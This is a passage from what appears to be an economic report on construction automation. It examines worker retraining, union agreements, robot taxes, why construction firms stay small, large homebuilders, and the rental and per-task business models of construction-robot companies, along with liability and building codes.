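Most current industry proposals involve training more people. The foundation of the retailer Lowe's, with partners including Nvidia and General Motors, wants to train one million craft workers by 2035 (Thibault, 2026, *The Lowe’s Foundation wants to train 1 million craft workers*). The leaders of ABC and NCCER support a training academy set up by Meta, according to Engineering News-Record's *NCCER, ABC Chiefs Throw Support Behind Meta’s America Workforce Academy*. Contractors also plan to spend more themselves (Obando, 2026, *Labor squeeze prompts revised construction workforce strategies*). But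 these are only plans, and the number of people trained is a poor guide to how many find lasting work.

Apprenticeships have a fairly good record. A study for the US Department of Labor in ten states found that apprentices earned about $6,600 more in the sixth year after enrolling than similar people who had not taken part. The study was not an experiment, so some of the difference may arise because people who choose apprenticeships are more determined than others. Many apprentices leave before finishing. Apprenticeships help displaced workers most when they teach skills that several trades need, since a narrow one could lead into another shrinking trade.

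Short retraining courses have done less well. In a large randomised trial of a federal job-training programme in the 2010s, offering workers money for training did not clearly raise their earnings over the next two and a half years. Benjamin Hyman found better results from a programme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade. Those accepted onto it earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers whose applications were rejected, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year.

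Longer courses can work even for people with physical jobs. Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Pernille Plato studied Danish workers who could no longer do their old jobs after accidents. Those who took degrees that built on their experience, as a carpenter might by studying construction management, later earned 25% more than before they were injured. They had several years of financial support, and some already had the qualifications to enter higher education, so an American roofer with a mortgage would find this much harder.

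### Union agreements on new machines

Building unions have sometimes tried to keep machine-made products off the site. In the 1960s, carpenters in Philadelphia refused to hang factory-prepared doors under an agreement that they would not handle doors "fitted prior to being furnished" to the job. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that the agreement was lawful because it protected work they had traditionally done. Such rules protect workers' hours but keep costs from falling, and they don't bind non-union competitors. About 40% of American construction workers belonged to unions in the early 1970s, compared with about 10% now.

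Unions have also negotiated for a share of the work or the savings. The painters' union works with Canvas, the maker of the drywall robot, so that union members operate the machines. The operating engineers' union has an agreement with Built Robotics, which automates heavy equipment, to train union members to use the technology. These agreements secure jobs for the workers who run the machines, but not for the rest of the crew.

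In a 1960 agreement with dockworkers, employers on the US West Coast won the freedom to bring in new machines and change working methods. In return, they paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed pay, and promised not to lay off fully registered workers. Productivity rose quickly, and employers saved much more than they paid. The agreement did less for casual workers. Construction would have trouble copying it because a port has a few employers that can't move, whereas hundreds of thousands of small building firms compete for work, and most have no union to negotiate with.

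### Taxes on robots

The usual argument for a robot tax is that existing taxes encourage firms to replace people. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimate that the United States taxes labour at more than 25%, compared with roughly 5% for equipment and software. A contractor may therefore buy a robot that lowers its tax bill but saves hardly any real resources. Raising the tax on capital or lowering the tax on wages would reduce this bias without requiring rules on whether machines such as self-driving excavators count as robots.

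Most economists who have calculated an ideal robot tax find that it should be small. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning put it at 1 to 3.7%. At the top rate, the tax on the bridge robot that rents for $3,600 a week would be $133 a week. If the robot ties steel for 16 hours a week, that is about $8 an hour, compared with a saving of $175, so the contractor would still rent it. The tax would mainly discourage machines that barely pay for themselves, which lower prices the least.

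Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles argue that a robot tax makes sense only until the workers who are too old to change occupation have retired. In their model, the best tax is zero after that. A permanent tax would keep making buildings more expensive after the workers it was meant to protect had retired. A government could help displaced workers by paying them the revenue directly, even if the tax slowed automation very little.

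## What automation could do to construction firms

A robot that works only a few hours a week can cost more than the crew it replaces, and most construction firms are too small to keep one busy. Automation might therefore favour large firms, although small firms survived the arrival of cranes and excavators, largely because they could use these machines without owning them.

### Why construction firms are small

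A roofing firm in Ohio can't serve customers in Texas without sending a crew there, and each new town has its own inspectors, suppliers and rivals. Most contractors therefore compete in a small area.

Demand also varies greatly over time. American builders started about 1.7 million single-family houses in 2005 and fewer than 450,000 in 2009. When demand falls, a builder that subcontracts most of its work can order less of it, whereas the British modular firms had to keep paying for their factories and staff.

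Because trades are specialised, subcontracting is cheaper than employing crews directly, even in good years. Suppose a builder finishes 20 houses a year and needs roofers for a week on each. Its own roofing crew would have work for only 20 weeks a year. A roofing firm working for two or three such builders can keep the same crew busy all year.

Subcontracting keeps fixed costs low, but it discourages investment. A subcontractor that pays for a faster method has to recover the money from short jobs, and each customer may give the next job to someone cheaper.

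D'Amico and colleagues found that in 2012, about 40% of workers in single-family housebuilding were at firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% in manufacturing. Firms with more than 100 employees earned less than 13% of housebuilding revenue, while firms with more than 500 earned about 80% of manufacturing revenue.

### Land-use rules and small projects

General building contractors got smaller after the early 1970s, which local markets and specialised trades don't explain. The share of their workers in establishments with more than 20 employees rose until 1972, then fell to 53% by 2016, while the share in manufacturing stayed at around 91%. D'Amico and colleagues blame land-use rules that make it harder to get large projects approved.

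In their model, larger projects cost less per house but are less likely to get a permit, so builders propose smaller ones. A hundred sites of two houses are harder to supervise than two sites of a hundred, so firms shrink too. Smaller firms have fewer houses over which to spread the cost of a new technique, so they invest less. An expensive licence would instead make firms larger, by driving some out and leaving more work for the rest.

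Large projects allowed Levitt & Sons to build houses quickly without robots in the late 1940s. On Long Island farmland, the company divided housebuilding into 26 steps and gave each step to a separate team, which moved along rows of nearly identical houses. By 1948 it was finishing more than 35 houses a day. Large projects have since become less important. Across the 167 counties in the study, the share of new single-family homes built in the largest 1% of projects fell from 37% in 1950–51 to 24% in 2018–19.

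American carmakers produced 4.8 cars per employee in 1939 and about 25 in 2020, according to NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity*, while productivity in housebuilding is now close to its 1930s level. The share of revenue that manufacturers spend on research and development is at least ten times that of construction firms.

D'Amico and colleagues used census records of about 107,000 construction firms to estimate how much small firm size reduces productivity. Firms with 500 or more employees completed over four times as many homes per employee as the smallest firms. Some of this difference may arise because more productive firms grow larger. If half of the difference is due to size, housebuilding firms would complete about 60% more homes per employee if they were as large as manufacturing firms. If only a tenth is due to size, the gain would be 12%.

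Even the fourfold difference is misleading, because it is based only on firms' own employees. D.R. Horton has roughly 14,000 employees and sold 87,168 homes in 2025, or about six per employee. At Potter's estimate of 86.5 hours per 100 square feet, a 2,000-square-foot house takes about 1,730 hours of site labour, which is most of a year's work for one person, so subcontractors' workers must have done most of the building.

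Revenue gives a fairer comparison, because D'Amico and colleagues could subtract what firms paid to subcontractors. On that measure, their results imply that a construction firm with 100 times as many employees has about 60% more revenue per employee, which is still a substantial advantage but far less than fourfold.

The evidence that land-use rules keep firms small is also mixed. Among firms that construct buildings, rules like San Francisco's are associated with 12% lower receipts per establishment than rules like Atlanta's, and with a share of workers at large firms that is about a third lower. But strictly regulated cities differ from others in ways that statistical controls can't fully remove. Atlanta has light rules and plenty of land, yet its projects are about as small as those elsewhere. In 1950, well before most of the rules existed, the median American project was a single house.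 Looser rules would probably allow more large projects, which would help automation, but many small firms would remain.

### Large builders without large workforces

Small firms employ most building workers, but a few large companies sell a growing share of new houses. The ten largest builders' share of new single-family homes sold rose from 8.7% in 1989 to 28.2% in 2006 and 43.6% in 2025, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Top Ten Builder Market Share Falls in 2025* (2026). The 2025 figure is 29.5% if the total also includes houses not built for sale, such as those owners commission on their own land.

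Local markets are more concentrated. In the 50 largest, the top ten builders in each sold an average of 78.9% of new homes in 2025, ranging from 53.4% in Nashville to 99.5% in Tucson (National Association of Home Builders, *Top Ten Builder Share Across Largest Housing Markets*, 2026).

Robots can't have caused this, because builders hardly used them. The bank Truist credits large builders' financial flexibility and in-house lending, which let them offer buyers cheaper mortgages when interest rates rose (FloorDaily's *Top Five Homebuilders Accounted for 35% of Sales in 2024* (2025)). Large builders can also buy land and materials in bulk. They can have all these advantages without employing the people who build the houses.

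Large housebuilders don't seem to own more equipment relative to their workforce either. Across all construction, a firm with 10% more employees had about 0.7% more capital per employee. Among firms that build only housing, D'Amico and colleagues found that larger firms had slightly less capital per employee. These figures date from 2012 and cover all equipment, so they are weak evidence about robots, but they are a reason to doubt that large housebuilders would automate first.

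### Who could share a machine

Suppose a robot costs $120,000 a year to own and saves $100 for every hour it works. Its owner needs 1,200 hours of work a year to break even. A contractor with only 300 hours of suitable work would save $30,000 and so lose $90,000 a year. A rental company serving five such contractors could spread the cost of ownership over 1,500 hours, which comes to $80 an hour before transport. If it charged $90 an hour, each contractor would gain $3,000 a year without buying a robot.

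If firms could not share automated equipment, the advantage would go to large integrated builders, which do much of the design, manufacturing and building themselves. A factory can't move between customers, and a robot that needs specially designed houses is of little use to a contractor who works from other people's drawings. The owner of such equipment would also need steady orders.

Small contractors could survive by sharing robots if the machines were cheap to move between jobs and the contractors needed them at different times. Five contractors could not share one robot if they all needed it in the same month.

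Machine makers and software suppliers could take most of the profit from automation if contractors had few alternatives. A supplier with no competitors could charge $99 an hour for the robot, leaving each contractor only $300 a year better off. Small firms would survive but hardly benefit from automation.

### Do large builders have enough volume?

Only the very largest American builders sell enough houses in each market to fill a factory there. In the earlier invented example, a factory with robots needed 750 sales a year to match the cost of site building. D.R. Horton is among the top ten builders in 47 of the 50 largest markets and sells an average of at most 1,850 homes a year in each. Meritage, the fifth-largest builder, sells about 15,000 homes a year, an average of at most 680 in each of the 22 markets where it is in the top ten. It could still fill a factory that served two neighbouring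 cities.

Large builders have recently been reducing their fixed assets. Many buy options on land instead of the land itself, and in 2025 Lennar moved much of its land into a separate company. Horton's deal with Promise Robotics likewise gives Horton factory-made parts without its having to own the factory. By contrast, NVR, another of the largest builders, makes wall panels and roof trusses in its own plants. The Japanese prefabricated-house maker Sekisui House bought the American builder M.D.C. Holdings for $4.9 billion in 2024, which gives Sekisui enough sales to try its methods on a large scale.

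In *Creative Destruction and Constructing the Built Environment*, the construction economist Gerard de Valence (2022) expects the industry to restructure about as much as it did between 1850 and 1900, when large contractors emerged, organised around steam-powered machinery. He expects family firms that do repairs to mostly keep their familiar methods, and other firms to invest in new technology to different degrees.

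In one of de Valence's scenarios, the firms best at combining site work with digitally made parts succeed. He writes that some would become manufacturers themselves, as large contractors were when they had their own carpentry workshops and brick pits. NVR, with its panel plants, fits this description better than Katerra, which tried to take over almost everything at once.

Smaller factories could weaken the advantage of large builders. Project-based work has offered few economies of scale, but de Valence thinks digital fabrication near the site could change this. The American company Reframe Systems plans to build whole homes with small robotic factories. If such a factory could break even on 100 homes a year, for example, a medium-sized builder could give it enough work.

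### From rented cranes to rented robots

A tower crane is expensive, needs specialists to put it up, and may be needed for only part of a project. Specialist companies therefore own many cranes and hire them out, often with an operator. Rental companies also came to own many excavators. In the United States, United Rentals bought hundreds of smaller rental companies after it was founded in 1997. Contractors now rent very roughly half of their equipment.

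Rental let a small groundwork firm use the same excavator as a national contractor. Large companies still emerged, but many of them rented out equipment. The same could happen with robots if they become as easy to transport and set up as excavators.

Early robot makers mostly tried to sell their machines, but contractors balked at prices of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Fortune's *Bricklaying robotics startup Monumental emerges from stealth* (2024). Several companies now charge for the work instead. Dusty Robotics (2024) advertises usage-based prices for its floor-marking robot. Equipment World's *A Robot Subcontractor?* reports that the Dutch company Monumental sells finished brick walls. The newsletter Bricks & Bytes reports that Gritt charges for each solar panel it installs and that TerraFirma bids for infrastructure jobs like any other contractor.

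Companies that automate excavators tend to charge for equipment and software. Gravis charges for its hardware and an annual software licence, and also offers leasing (Sacra's *Gravis Robotics*). Bedrock similarly charges an installation fee and a subscription (Sacra's *Bedrock Robotics*). Gravis and the British rental company Flannery also offer excavators with Gravis's system already fitted, Construction Briefing reports.

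| Company | What the customer pays for | Firms that could lose business |
|---|---|---|
| Dusty Robotics | Amount of floor marking | Surveying and layout firms |
| Monumental | Finished walls | Bricklaying subcontractors |
| Gritt | Solar panels installed | Solar installation subcontractors |
| TerraFirma | A whole earthmoving job | Earthmoving contractors |
| Gravis, Bedrock | Equipment and software | Contractors that don't adopt the system |

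Paying by the task protects small general contractors but not necessarily small subcontractors. A general contractor that hires Monumental to lay bricks doesn't need its own robot, but a bricklaying firm loses the job. By contrast, an automated excavator from Flannery could help a small groundwork firm stay competitive.

Subcontracting makes it easier for robot companies to enter the industry. General contractors are used to hiring another firm for a task without telling it how to do the work, says Salar al Khafaji, chief executive of the bricklaying-robot company Monumental, in Wessling's *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction* (2026). When Monumental's robots couldn't build corners, the company paid masons to build them and absorbed the cost. A contractor that had bought the robots would have had to solve this problem itself, al Khafaji says in IO+'s *How Monumental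 taught robots to think like masons* (2026).

These businesses are still small. Monumental has more than 150 robots, which work in teams of three, and has built just over 100 homes as well as some other projects. That is about two homes per team over the company's life, although many of the robots may be new. Bedrock's first operator-free excavators started work in Texas and Nevada in 2026, but so far they are all new machines that Bedrock fitted out itself (Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off*), so small firms cannot yet have their old excavators converted.

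### Who would keep the profit

Monumental's prices suggest that robot companies may keep much of the saving at first. Bricks & Bytes' *Construction Robotics Mastery* puts the cost of robotic bricklaying at €0.80 to €1.00 a brick, compared with €1.20 to €1.50 for traditional bricklaying. But another issue of Bricks & Bytes reports that Monumental charges about as much as a human crew. If both are right, the robots cut costs by about a third and customers get little of that saving. Monumental has not published its profit margins or how often its robots stand idle, so its real costs could be much higher.

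While bricklayers are scarce, contractors may be happy to pay a robot company as much as they would pay human bricklayers. Competition from other robot companies would bring that price down, but al Khafaji sees few rivals in building walls. Earthmoving is more competitive, with at least five companies working on automated machines. Bedrock, Gravis and TerraFirma recently raised a combined $585 million. If their systems fit several makes of excavator, contractors could switch suppliers without replacing their excavators.

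Data may be harder to replace than machines. Monumental had trained its software on red and other lighter bricks, then learned a couple of weeks before a job that the bricks would be black. The software couldn't recognise them until the company retrained it. A supplier that has met thousands of such problems could have a long lead over a new competitor, even one with a better robot arm.

Established equipment makers are also buying robot companies. In January 2026 JLG, which makes lifting platforms, announced that it had bought Canvas, the maker of the drywall robot (ENR's *JLG Buys San Francisco Drywall Robotics Automation Company Canvas*). JLG already supplies rental companies, so the purchase could help small drywall firms get access to the robot. It also gives one large manufacturer control of the machine, its software and its spare parts.

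A contractor that can't repair its own robot, or move its site records to another system, is in a weak position when the subscription comes up for renewal. Farmers may already face the repair problem. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere, which also makes excavators, alleging that the company restricted access to the software needed to repair its farm equipment.

Software companies have been consolidating for longer. *Construction 4.0 and its potential impact on people* (Sherratt, Dowsett and Sherratt, 2020) reports that Autodesk, which makes design software, had made around 69 acquisitions. It warns that whoever owns the technology could become more powerful than any traditional building profession. That is possible where one company's software links the design, the robots and the payments, but few construction firms work that way yet.

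### Trades, professions and contracts

In *Implications of Construction 4.0 to the workforce and organizational structures* (2022), García de Soto and colleagues examined the jobs involved in building a concrete wall with a robot. They expect conventional and robotic building to coexist for a time, which would make jobs more varied and create new roles for both managers and site workers. They also argue that total employment need not fall in the long run, but a study of one wall can only identify possible jobs and can't show how many people would hold them.

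Sherratt and colleagues are more pessimistic about skilled trades. They point to reinforced concrete, which replaced craft workers with engineers who oversaw its use and unskilled workers who poured it. Robots could divide bricklaying in the same way, with a few technicians running the machines and lower-paid workers supplying the bricks. Jobs can also disappear without robots taking over their tasks. Computers made typesetters unnecessary at London's newspapers, and a new way of making walls could similarly eliminate work that robots can't yet do.

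They argue from history and the philosophy of Jacques Ellul, not new data, so they can't show how likely this is. De Valence expects machines to assist building workers instead of replacing them, but he has no measurements of future jobs either.

Professionals could lose some control too. Sherratt and colleagues describe a Swedish project on which skill with the shared digital model allowed a technology coordinator to take over design meetings. In South Africa, specialists in such models gained power in a similar way, but architects and engineers regained some of it by learning the software. The shift may therefore be temporary where the skills are easy to learn.

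Contracts would have to change as well. Often, an architect finishes the design before contractors bid to build it. A robot may need thicker walls or more precise drawings, but by the time the contractor who knows this joins the project, changing the design is expensive. Clients can avoid this problem by hiring a designer and builder together, or by paying a contractor for advice during design. Either approach gives the builder, and perhaps the robot supplier, more say over the design.

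### Liability, bidding and codes

A McKinsey partner explained in Fortune (2019) why contractors don't want to be the first to use a robot: "If there's an accident, who is at fault?" Under standard British rental terms, a contractor that hires a crane with its operator is generally responsible for the operator's mistakes. But an accident with a self-driving excavator could come from faulty software, a damaged sensor or an error in the site plan. Companies like Monumental make liability simpler for customers by taking responsibility for their own machines, as any subcontractor would.

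Robots can also move risk from one firm to another. Tessa Lau, head of Dusty Robotics, says in Autodesk's *Digital Builder Ep 138* that general contractors used to leave the risk of marking floors wrongly to subcontractors. If the general contractor has a robot mark the floor for every trade at once, the trades can spot conflicts earlier. But the general contractor may have to pay if a line is in the wrong place and three subcontractors follow it.

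Competitive bidding leaves little money for experiments. On a $1 million job with a 3% profit margin, a failed $30,000 robot trial would use up the whole profit. Public clients often have to accept bids from many firms, which makes it hard to design a building around one company's machine. A private housebuilder that repeats its own designs has more freedom, which is one advantage for large integrated firms.

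Building codes are a bigger obstacle to new building systems than to robots that copy existing work. A brick wall is the same product whether a mason or a robot lays it, so it usually needs no new type of approval. A 3D-printed wall is a new product, and although the 2021 model code for American houses includes an appendix on 3D printing, the appendix applies only where a state or local government adopts it. A firm with bricklaying robots can therefore work as a subcontractor in many towns more easily than a manufacturer can sell the same new kind of house in all of them.
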